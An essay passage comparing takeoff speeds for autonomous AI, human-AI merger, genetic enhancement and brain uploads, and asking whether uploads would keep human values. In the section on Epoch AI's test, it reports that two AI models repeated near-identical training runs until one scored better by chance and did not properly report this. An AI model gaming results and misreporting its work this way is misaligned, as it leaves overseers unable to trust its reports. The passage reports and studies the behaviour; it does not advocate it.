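Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different conclusion from METR's. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, based on a survey of twelve senior managers and specialists and an internal index of 92 tests. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human work. After 1 April the index rose by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, and the laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing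 power.

The two companies' results are closer than they sound. The rise in DeepMind's index amounts to 30 per cent, which is the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Half a year of noisy data can hide an effect of that size, so "no significant acceleration" does not mean there was none. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the recent leap in the company's models to AI's growing part in its own development. That may reflect newer models than Argon. But he was speaking to a newspaper as the head of a company that wants to look competitive, while the October report at least contains measurements.

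None of these figures shows whether AI could carry out a whole round by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and told them to invent a better method for the later stages of training. It judged their work against a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The models had no internet access and had to find the idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

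On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Its method also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15 per cent, which apparently came from techniques Sol had copied. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and neither properly reported doing so.

Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data did better but still didn't match its result, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. A single task is limited evidence about AI research in general, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly. But the misleading reports could limit the speed of the loop, because if people have to check every result, that step stays at human pace.

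The 2026 evidence thus indicates that AI has sped up the work it can do under human direction, but has helped much less in choosing what to try. How long this difference will last is disputed. According to iXBT, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI largely by itself, would begin within three to twelve months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts assume that AI will take over the choice of ideas as steadily as it took over coding.

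### How a person in the loop limits merger

A merger keeps a person in the loop on purpose. If a share h of the work stays at human pace and the rest runs k times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If 5 per cent of the work in a project stays at human pace and the rest runs 1,000 times faster, the whole project runs about 20 times faster. In a project that used to take a year, the human part still takes 18 days and everything else takes about eight hours. Making the AI a million times faster would save at most another eight hours.

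Reducing the person's share has far more effect. At 1 per cent, the same AI makes the project about 91 times faster, and at 0.1 per cent about 500 times. But at that level the person contributes less than nine hours to what was a year's work, and the merger begins to resemble an autonomous AI with an occasional adviser. In a race with AI systems that need no human input, people would be under constant pressure to reduce their share. These speed estimates don't show whether such a person could still keep the AI's goals in line with their own.

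An interface could help the person do their part faster, most obviously by sending information between brain and computer more quickly than fingers and eyes allow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) give a reason to doubt this. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing carries about 10 bits a second. They get similar figures for speech, memory contests and fast video games, whereas the sense organs take in about a billion bits a second.

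Zheng and Meister attribute the limit to the brain's central processing, which seems to handle one train of thought at a time, rather than to the muscles. If they are right, a faster connection out of the brain would carry little extra information. They suggest that a telephone would work as well as a bundle of electrodes, since engineers designed it for the rate of human speech. At ten bits a second, a person would produce 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day, or about 58,000 words of ordinary English.

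The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object, in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Standing, walking and recovering from a stumble all require a great deal of rapid, unconscious control. This is a good objection to the number as a measure of the whole brain, but it does little to strengthen the case for merger, because keeping one's balance does not help to design an AI.

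A more relevant doubt is that the estimate counts only choices that show up in behaviour. A mathematician may think for an hour and then write down one line, and nobody knows how much useful information a device could read from the brain during that hour. The number of bits is also a poor measure of their value. A single "no" can stop a bad project, so someone who only approves or rejects plans may have a large influence at a very low data rate, though they still have to understand the plans first, which takes time.

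### What implants can do

Current brain implants are designed for people who can't move or speak, and they don't yet match healthy hands and voices. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, puts 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. In 2024, its first user moved a cursor to targets on a screen at 8 bits a second, while the company's engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. By January 2026, Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials. Another company, Synchron, avoids opening the skull by inserting its device through a blood vessel, but the device has only 16 electrodes and offers much simpler control.

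Other implants decode attempted speech. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, by Francis Willett and colleagues (2023), reported 62 words a minute with a large vocabulary, but about one word in four was wrong. A year later, *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, by Nicholas Card and colleagues, reported more than 97 per cent accuracy at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the pace of normal conversation. By Zheng and Meister's method, that speed is less than 3 bits a second. This was an enormous gain for a man who could no longer speak intelligibly, but it would give a healthy scientist nothing that a keyboard doesn't already provide.

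Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced itself in January 2026 with about 250 million dollars from OpenAI and other investors. It describes its purpose as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. It wants to reach many more neurons by using molecules instead of electrodes, and ultrasound to carry signals, without placing implants in brain tissue. This might remove the surgical limit, but Merge Labs has not yet shown that such a device works in people, and a better signal would not by itself make anyone think faster.

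In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) makes a related criticism of brain-computer interfaces, that programmers do not know what a computer should do with signals from neurons to make them useful for thought. He sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons already organise themselves around the signals they receive. Long-range wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. Artificial links could add to this wiring within one brain, or connect two people's brains.

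Benson-Tilsen thinks brain implants would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, and current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also tend to kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons can't simply insert a thousand times as many. Two people linked by implants might benefit somewhat from far fewer connections, but it is unclear whether they would be better at hard problems or just quicker at talking to each other.

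Neural recording has historically improved slowly. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that pace, going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or about seventy years. Heavy investment and AI-assisted engineering could shorten this considerably. They would do less to speed up the rest of each round of improvement, because each new device has to be tested for safety in people over months or years, and those people then have to learn to use it. Neuralink needed more than seven years from its founding to its first human patient.

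### Genetic enhancement and the wait for adulthood

Embryo selection is the simplest genetic method, and a few companies already sell it. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Selecting embryos for IQ yields a small gain. The best of ten embryos will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, but siblings vary only about 70 per cent as much as unrelated people. Benson-Tilsen cites a polygenic score that explains just over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which means a correlation of about 0.35 between score and IQ. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.7 and 0.35 gives 0.37 standard deviations, or between 5 and 6 IQ points. Choosing from a hundred embryos would raise the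 gain to only about 9 points. These figures are optimistic, because part of a score's predictive power comes from the homes people grow up in. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the weaker scores of that time.

Iterated selection repeats the choice many times before anyone is born. Benson-Tilsen favours a version that uses cells instead of embryos. Laboratories would put cultured cells through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's chromosomes when eggs and sperm form, then select the best resulting cells, combine them and repeat the process. If someone develops the technique, he expects it to raise the polygenic score by more than 10 standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly 100,000 dollars. If the score's correlation with IQ is about one third, that would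 raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Another approach is to pick the best individual chromosomes and assemble them in one cell. Editing changes the genetic variants directly in stem cells, typically with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

These figures extrapolate to scores 10 standard deviations above the mean, which no living person has, so nobody knows whether the small effects would still add up there. Benson-Tilsen aims for people 7 standard deviations above the mean, about one in a trillion, because he thinks nobody alive today can work out how to make advanced AI safe. At a correlation of one third, this would take 21 standard deviations of selection, so more accurate scores would also be needed.

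Genetic enhancement may also have limits. If a simple change could have made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that needs more energy was a danger when food was scarce but is hardly a disadvantage now. Laboratories can also select far more strongly than nature did.

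The main technical obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that determine which genes are active in a cell. Eggs and sperm normally acquire the right marks as they form. A cell grown for months in a laboratory may have the wrong ones, and an embryo made from it may not develop properly. Nobody has solved this problem, but some methods might avoid part of it by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm.

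Even if all of this worked, the intelligence loop could not complete a round until the first enhanced children became adults and joined the research, however many rounds of selection had taken place in the laboratory. Researchers would also have to wait years to learn whether the method had produced healthy and unusually able people. In the meantime, they could start a new cohort every year, but only with methods that unenhanced scientists had devised.

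An AI company that completed a round of improvement every six months would complete forty in the 20 years it took one genetically enhanced cohort to grow up. If each round improved the AI by only 10 per cent, the gains would compound to about 45-fold.

Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen puts its optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 standard deviations, less than he expects from changing the genome before birth. Many cells would not receive the edits, the tools can damage DNA, and some of the relevant genes act in childhood. He also mentions signalling molecules that might give adults back a child's capacity for learning, but has not studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Changing the genome before birth, the genetic method with the strongest expected effect, therefore has the slowest improvement cycle.

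Benson-Tilsen cautions that the numbers in his summary of the methods are made up, and any date for strong enhancement is a guess, though we do know how long children take to grow up. If scientists solved the remaining problems by 2036 and the first enhanced children were born a year later, they would turn twenty in 2057. AI could shorten the laboratory work but not childhood. If the research would otherwise take twenty years, finishing it instantly would only cut the total wait from forty years to twenty.

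The obvious objection is that AI will come first. Benson-Tilsen assumed that some decades remained and that this was probably enough time, but the evidence from 2026 makes that harder to believe. He also argues that delaying AI helps only if people have a way to use the extra time, and that raising more capable people would be one. This supports combining enhancement with a long halt in AI development, but it does not make a halt more likely. Without a halt, people born with today's abilities will have to deal with the first superintelligent AI if it arrives before the 2050s.

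## How fast uploaded minds could take off

A scan of an adult's brain would already contain the adult's skills, so an upload would not have to grow up. Copying the resulting program would produce a second skilled adult as soon as the data had been transferred. Unlike a human-machine merger, an upload also has no biological part that holds the rest to the brain's pace. The speed of this takeoff depends mainly on how much an upload costs to run when the first one works, and on how much of its work has to wait for physical processes.

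### What changes when a mind is software

The people who control an upload can run it faster, copy it, pause it and edit it. At a thousand times human speed, one day lasts about 2.7 years for the upload, and a four-year degree takes a day and a half. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of uploads, the economist Robin Hanson assumes that the cost of running an upload rises in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. One upload at a thousand times human speed would then cost as much as a thousand at human speed and do the same amount of thinking.

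Many copies are better for work that divides easily, while a few very fast uploads are better for research in which each step depends on the last. Speed also helps with coordination. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson describes a company of 341 people where each manager supervises four people. A single upload running 21 times faster than the others could replace the top 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another.

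Copying also reduces the training time needed per worker. If an engineer trains for 10,000 hours and a company then makes 1,000 copies, the training comes to ten hours per copy.

An upload costs almost nothing to keep idle while it waits for a result. Saving a version also makes experiments on the mind easier to reverse. Researchers could edit one copy, run it for a subjective year beside an unedited one, and go back to the saved version if the change did harm. At a thousand times human speed, the trial would take less than nine hours. Researchers would still need to know which edits were worth trying, and Hanson assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that only a limited set of small changes is useful.

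### Work that has to wait

Suppose a new chip takes a year to design and another year to manufacture. Uploads running a thousand times faster than humans would finish the design in about nine hours, but manufacturing would still take a year, so the whole project would go only twice as fast. Slow physical steps would also limit laboratory work. If such an upload controlled a human-sized robot, an arm movement that took one second would seem to last 17 minutes. Hanson calculates that a body that felt natural at this speed would be about a millimetre tall, too small to handle most ordinary equipment.

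Research on uploading itself includes several steps that no amount of thinking can speed up, according to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Nerve cells grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them, and chemically preparing a human brain for scanning takes at least several weeks. By the memo's estimate, the first human upload would take about six months at the very best, and more probably over a year, even if superintelligent AI planned everything. Improving the program that runs an existing upload doesn't require a new scan, but any improvements that depend on new facts about neurons have to wait for laboratory work.

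Today's chips could not run an upload a thousand times faster than a person. By the memo's estimate, one upload would occupy about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors and could run at up to about five times human speed. The program has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any begins the next. At ten times human speed, each step must finish within 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At a thousand times, the limit would be a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. Chips designed for the purpose might do far better, but a forecast that relies on a thousandfold speed-up assumes such chips as well as a successful upload.

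### The last obstacle

The size of the jump depends on which of the three technologies behind uploading comes last: scanning, computing power or the models of neurons. If computing power comes last, the first project to succeed can barely afford to run one upload, and the number grows only as computers get cheaper. If scanning or the neuron models come last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and the project can run many copies at once. Anders Sandberg, who studies future technologies at Oxford, and the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman made this argument about AI in a talk that *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises. They call the spare computing power a hardware overhang, and Sandberg adds that it could occur with uploads too.

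Suppose a project has $1 billion a year to spend on running uploads when the last obstacle to uploading is overcome. It could run 1,000 uploads if each cost $1 million a year, or a million if each cost $1,000. If the price of computing halved every year, a ten-year delay in neuroscience would be enough to turn the first case into the second. The memo puts the price of running one upload at present cloud rates at about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, so $1 billion a year would run fewer than three.

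Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the argument into a simulation. He drew random values for the level of detail an upload needs, the project's budget, the future price of computing and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take, and repeated this 100,000 times. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the runs in which uploading succeeded, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When he used another set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent and computing power in only 32 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the model which requirement will be met last, and Sandberg warns that its results largely reflect his guesses.

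Sandberg's model compares outcomes by the size of the overhang, measured as the number of uploads a million dollars can run when the technology arrives. If computing power comes last, that number is between a thousandth and one, because the model assumes project budgets of $1 million to $1 billion. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, the number is typically below a thousand, but in some cases it reaches the billions. These extreme cases require an unexpectedly simple brain and a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them.

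The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers can emulate small animals years before anyone can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, success may come suddenly after decades in which outsiders thought the field was making no progress. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggests a reason to expect an abrupt jump. Engineers normally design a technology piece by piece, whereas uploading copies a finished design.

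But the first copies of that design may not work well. According to the memo, most existing brain simulations keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn, and a human upload built this way might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Even a million such uploads would be useless as researchers. If learning turns out to be a separate problem that takes years to solve, the world would have a warning after all, though computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

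### Hanson and Shulman on who gains

In November 2008, Hanson and Shulman debated on Hanson's blog what would happen after the first successful upload. Both expected fast growth, but they disagreed about whether it would spread through the economy or stay within one project. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means a very rapid burst of self-improvement.

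In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expects dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. The winner would hardly be more than a year ahead, because there are few different ways to do it and the news would attract enormous investment. It would then have to make its uploads cheaper. A few insights might help a great deal, but most savings would come from thousands of small improvements, which competitors could discover or copy. Once uploads cost less than the workers they replaced, some project would begin to sell the uploads' work. The leading company might make trillions of dollars, and the leading country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson thinks neither would control the world.

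Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" begins at the moment when an uploaded engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. From then on, the project can use its uploads to improve uploads, and the supply of experts no longer limits its progress. The limit is how many computers it has. Shulman describes this with three quantities: s, the researcher-years that have gone into the design so far; h, the project's hardware; and e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

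ds/dt = h × e(s)

and more knowledge raises e, so the same hardware can run more researchers. Suppose that e rises in proportion to s and that both double every year. With ten times the hardware they double about every five weeks, and after a year the project can run about a thousand times as many researchers on each computer.

A project of 2,000 people would increase its workforce by half if it gained 1,000 uploads, and 500-fold if it gained a million. Shulman thought a government would probably nationalise the project and give it a large share of the country's computers. A private project might stay hidden and pay for hardware by selling music, games and books that its uploads produced.

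The equation overstates how fast uploads could take off. The efficiency e must have a ceiling, since running a mind takes some minimum amount of computation. The project could also be short of compute, as AI research is, because copies and experiments would compete for the same hardware.

Hanson objected that a project gives up rental income when it uses an upload for research. If an upload rents for $200,000 a year, using it for research costs the project $200,000, even if running it costs only $50,000. Cheap uploads would therefore make the project rich, but rich competitors can pay for research too. Shulman replied that only the leader would know the efficient design, so its research would bring a far higher return, and selling too early would risk revealing the design. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that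 this works only if lenders trust the courts to enforce repayment, and the courts might be unable to enforce it against a project that had won such a race.

Hanson is right about the accounting, but the value of a lead also depends on how fast the uploads run. At a thousand times human speed, the one-year lead he allows gives each upload a thousand years of thought, enough for many small improvements. At five times human speed, it gives only five years, and competitors would probably catch up. A lead is also worth more if the leader can run more copies. Shulman's scenario is therefore most plausible if neuroscience is the last piece to arrive and computers are already cheap, and Hanson's is more plausible if computing hardware is the last piece.

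Yudkowsky thought uploads that were merely faster and cheaper would be "more of the same", not an intelligence explosion. He also questioned whether engineers could cut costs by several orders of magnitude without understanding how the brain works, and argued that if they did understand it that well, they could make the uploads more intelligent. Hanson replied that the first upload would probably copy far more detail than necessary, so engineers could leave much of it out.

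The 2026 memo gives an example that supports Hanson. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a simple simulation performs more than 99.9 per cent of the updates to their connections when no signal has arrived. A program that updates a connection only when a signal arrives would run perhaps 10 to 50 times more efficiently, and its programmers would not need to know anything about how people think. Further gains in efficiency might well require such knowledge, and then Yudkowsky's point would apply.

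### Growth after the first uploads

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson later estimated that an economy with uploads would double every few weeks, compared with about every fifteen years today. Even doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times as large in a year. Growth is slower today because companies can build machines quickly but not workers, and a worker with twice as many machines produces less than twice as much. In a standard model in which a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26 per cent. If factories can make the computers that uploads run on, they can double machines and workers together, which doubles output.

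The estimate comes partly from the time factories need to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly from how much growth sped up when foragers became farmers and farmers became industrial workers. It does not depend on fast thinking, which Hanson says would add little to growth. Two past transitions are weak evidence for the size of the next. The factory argument is better, but an economy can't grow faster for long than its slowest-growing essential input. For uploads that input would be computer chips, and a chip plant takes years to build. Uploads might find quicker ways to build one, but doing it in a few weeks would require a very different kind of manufacturing.

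An economy that doubled every month would double about once every 83 subjective years for an upload running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson expects the entire era to last only a year or two of calendar time. *The Age of Em* also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive, which now looks unlikely. If autonomous AI is already cheaper by then, as predicted in the memo, companies will have little reason to run uploads.

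The transition to this economy could be slower. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson expects a transition of roughly a decade, probably within the next few centuries, after which output may double every few months or faster. A transition that long might count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance, his word for how hard a system is to improve, could be high until the first upload works and then fall, because engineers would have a complete mind to simplify and adjust. According to *Summary*, Thorstad accepts that recalcitrance would probably fall after such a breakthrough but sees no reason to expect it to stay low long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

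Hanson expects the easy savings to come first, which supports Thorstad here, and some of them may come before the breakthrough. Engineers already know how to skip the empty updates, so they would probably do so to run the first upload at all. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* makes a similar objection to hardware overhangs, which can happen only once. However, if the remaining savings made uploads a hundred times cheaper to run, a project with 1,000 copies could soon run 100,000. That increase could decide a contest between rivals even if improvement became difficult again the following month.

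### Whether the order of research affects the danger

If a late breakthrough produces a sharper jump, it may be safer for uploads to arrive early, as *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes. The first uploads would then run on slower computers, so they would be fewer or slower and would change the world more gradually. Institutions could respond to a few expensive uploads before they had to deal with millions.

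They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people could then be among the first uploads. If scanning came last, a project might succeed with a single brain and fill every available computer with copies of that person. Any flaw in the person's character or in the scan would then be in every copy.

These two recommendations can conflict. Scanning brains early and then waiting decades for neuroscience would provide many different people to upload, but also create a large hardware overhang. The safest order would be to finish scanning and neuroscience before there is enough computing power to run uploads. Nobody can choose this order, because demand for computers comes from the whole economy, above all from AI. Sandberg considered speeding up scanning and neuroscience so that uploads would arrive while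 computers were still the limit, but acknowledged that the neuroscience might stall anyway, in which case the effort would not prevent the overhang.

Computer security also matters, because Hanson's economy of buyers and sellers assumes that projects pay for the computers they use. Eckersley and Sandberg judge uploading comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but if computing power is easy to steal, a project could run more copies of its uploads on other people's machines and upset the balance of power between countries. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software, assuming the computers running uploads can be kept secure. If those computers can't be secured, openness might make things worse by giving attackers the software too.

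### The four routes compared

The ranges below are rough. The lower figure for uploads assumes they run about a thousand times faster than humans. At five times human speed, an edit that needs a subjective year of observation would take about ten weeks to test.

| Route | Generation time | Main limit | Likely shape of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | Days to months for software, years for chips | Computing power and experiments | Accelerating at first, then fast but steady once rounds stop getting shorter |
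| Uploads | Hours to months for software and edits, years for chips | The price of computing when the last obstacle falls, and laboratory work | Gradual if computing power comes last; a sudden jump if scanning or neuroscience does |
| Merger | Several years | Medical trials and the pace of the brain | Slow while the person does a real share of the work, closer to that of AI as the share shrinks |
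| Intelligence amplification, by genetic means | About twenty years | Childhood | Slow, over several human generations |

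## Whether an uploaded person would keep human values

A fast takeoff is less worrying if the mind that takes off already cares about people. Uploading seems to offer this, because it starts with a human brain and therefore with human motives. The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. People have roughly acceptable values.
2. A faithful upload copies those values.
3. The values survive greater speed and intelligence.

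If all three are true, an upload is aligned because of its human origin, and nobody has to work out how to specify human values in a program.

### The case for starting with a person

Specifying human values is very hard. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Danaher (2014) points out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that a superintelligent robot with this rule might put everyone into an artificial coma, where nothing could hurt them. Its programmers could rule out comas, but other loopholes would remain. A babysitter with the same instructions would never think of drugging the children, and probably couldn't list everything the instructions left out. An upload of the babysitter would have the same unstated understanding, even if no scientist could find it in the brain.

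Bostrom calls this approach augmentation, one of his four ways of selecting a system's motives. The others are to write the goals directly, to limit the system to goals of narrow scope, and to give it a procedure for working out what people would want. *Superintelligence 14*, another part of the reading group's notes, describes augmentation as starting with a creature whose motives are already desirable and making it smarter. Bostrom thought this might look attractive if the other methods proved too difficult. However, developers need a mind to enhance, so they can't use augmentation if AI built from scratch comes first.

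In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers a plan in which AI systems do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. But people may fail to get such work out of AI safely, since that already requires some success in giving AI good values. In that case, he suggests an "enhanced human labor" path, in which people become more capable and solve the problem themselves. These enhanced people would have human values by default. Uploading is the only form of enhancement he knows of that would be both fast and easy to scale up, because the others leave the researchers with biological brains.

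Yudkowsky supports this path too. According to a January 2024 strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Carlsmith quotes in an earlier essay, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares believe that humanity should first enhance people, for example by uploading them. It should leave technical alignment to these smarter successors rather than attempt it at its current level of ability. The institute's leaders would combine this with a global pause in AI development, since uploading might take a long time. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent AI to kill everyone, so his support for uploading does not come from a general trust in powerful minds.

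The plan also requires uploads to stay decent only until they finish a research project, which is much easier than governing the world well forever. Even so, Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on uploading, which would probably still require AI companies to slow down considerably. He adds that anyone who doubts that expert-level AI researchers could solve alignment has to explain why enhanced people would do better. It might even be easier to give good motives to an AI than to an upload, because developers work hard to shape an AI's motives.

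### Whether people's values are good enough

Most people never do anything terrible, but they also never have much power over others. Carlsmith argues that we feel comfortable with human motives largely because society controls what each individual can do. History does not show that people routinely turn down a chance to take over when they are likely to succeed. Someone who has always kept promises to equals, in a country with police and courts, has given little evidence of what they would do if nobody could stop them.

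The choice of person therefore matters a great deal. Danaher contrasts a superintelligent Florence Nightingale with a superintelligent Hitler, and warns that repeated enhancement could magnify flaws much smaller than Hitler's. The first volunteers may also be unusual, because early scanning methods will probably destroy the brain and so appeal most to people who don't mind extreme risks. Such people may be too reckless to experiment safely on their own minds. Using the preserved brains of people who have died might widen the choice.

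Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, describes a problem that choosing the person carefully would not solve. Machine-learning systems often work well on data like their training data and fail badly on anything else. Some also make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them, such as a photograph altered slightly so that a program misidentifies it. Dai suspects that human values have similar weaknesses, which he calls human safety problems. Our moral reactions developed in a narrow range of conditions and may be close to random outside it.

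One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be sentient have evolved by accident. Intuition gives little guidance on whether it is wrong to switch the game off, whether it is all right if the player saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy. Never switching anything off isn't safe either, because it could waste resources that might do far more good elsewhere. An upload would face such questions about its own life from the first day, starting with whether deleting a copy of itself counts as killing someone.

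Dai also describes how even well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values. It could give people power faster than they develop morally, or offer pleasures that work like addictive video games but are much stronger. If it searches for the arguments that people find most convincing, it may find some that are wrong. An upload could corrupt its own values in the same ways.

Other AI researchers think the comparison with machine learning goes too far, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can correct each other, but points to Nazism and cults as cases where both failed. One participant in the debate puts more trust in intuition. A grand theory may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and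 the gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that prevents the killing.

There is no good evidence about how much change human values can survive. People have kept recognisably human values through the invention of farming, cities and nuclear weapons, which suggests that moral judgement does not break down whenever conditions change. But none of these inventions let people alter their own brains, on which moral judgement depends.

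Uploading could also make human judgement more reliable. Dai suggests placing uploads in a familiar and supportive virtual world, where they have company and are protected from manipulation. They might then give better advice than people living ordinary lives. But these conditions are hard to combine with the enhanced-labour path, where uploads would be much faster than everyone else and would work on a problem nobody has faced before.

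### Whether the copy would be faithful

A scan of a brain shows its structure, but not everything about how its cells behave. Researchers may never be able to record the activity of every neuron in a living human brain, for physical and ethical reasons. An uploading project would have to fill these gaps, and machine learning is an obvious way to do it. Programmers would use an adjustable model for each mechanism they did not understand, and train these models until the upload as a whole worked properly.

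Training rewards performance, and a project can easily check whether an upload solves a problem or talks sensibly. It is much harder to check whether the upload reached its answer as the original person would have, or would make the same choice in a new moral dilemma. Very different mechanisms can perform equally well, and training may produce any of them, so using it to fill a gap can make an upload more capable without making it more like the person. Language models already imitate human writing well without working as a brain does.

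For example, suppose two learning rules both fit all of a project's data, which covers only a few days of the person's life. Under one rule, the upload stays fond of absent friends for years, as the person would have, while under the other the fondness fades within months. The data can't show which rule is right. If the second rule happens to make the upload better at solving problems, training will favour it. The upload would then behave like the person at first but gradually become someone else.

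Such gaps are likely in learning, which most existing brain simulations lack. Learning depends on slow changes in cells that let people form memories and concepts, and scientists understand these changes much less well than fast electrical signals.

Defenders of uploading can reply that a copy need not be perfect. People lose brain cells, run fevers and take drugs, and usually remain the same person, which is a good reason to think an upload can leave out some detail. But evolution made brains robust against damage that animals encounter, which may not include the errors of a computer model. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* observes that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically. Some do so while leaving intelligence almost intact. A project that mainly tested its upload's abilities might miss this kind of damage.

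The project could run better tests by asking volunteers about hundreds of moral dilemmas before the scan, giving the uploads similar ones afterwards, and having old friends talk to them. These tests would expose a badly damaged personality, but not a difference that took years to appear. If the process does not preserve human motives, Carlsmith counts the result as AI labour rather than enhanced human labour. A project could easily produce such a system while believing that it had uploaded a person. Even a failed attempt could leave a partial emulation that AI developers might use.

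### How values could drift

A perfect copy of a person would still change over time, as everyone does. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought study of whether advanced AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years, lists common reasons people's goals change. They include hunger and other bodily conditions, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Engineers could keep an upload's simulated body young and well fed, but its social life would be harder to preserve.

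To an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a friend outside who took one minute to answer a question would seem to take almost 17 hours. The upload could slow down for conversations, but then it would lose much of the benefit of being fast. It could also live with other uploads running at the same speed. Humans evolved in small bands, so a few dozen companions might be enough to keep it sane. However, the values of a small group's members can drift together, and more than five years would pass for the group if its human supervisors took a weekend off.

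Self-editing could change an upload much faster. People can change their habits with effort, but they cannot redesign their own neurons. Bostrom (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, calls a mind autopotent if it has complete power over itself and complete knowledge of itself. An upload that could edit its own program would have great power over itself long before it understood what it was changing.

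An upload might not protect its values the way a system built to compute pi would, because people don't have one clear goal. Their desires conflict, and they often wish some of those desires would go away. For example, an upload might reduce its anxiety and discover too late that anxiety had been keeping it careful. In his comparison of enhancement methods, Benson-Tilsen gives brain emulation the highest risk of value drift, though he made up the numbers.

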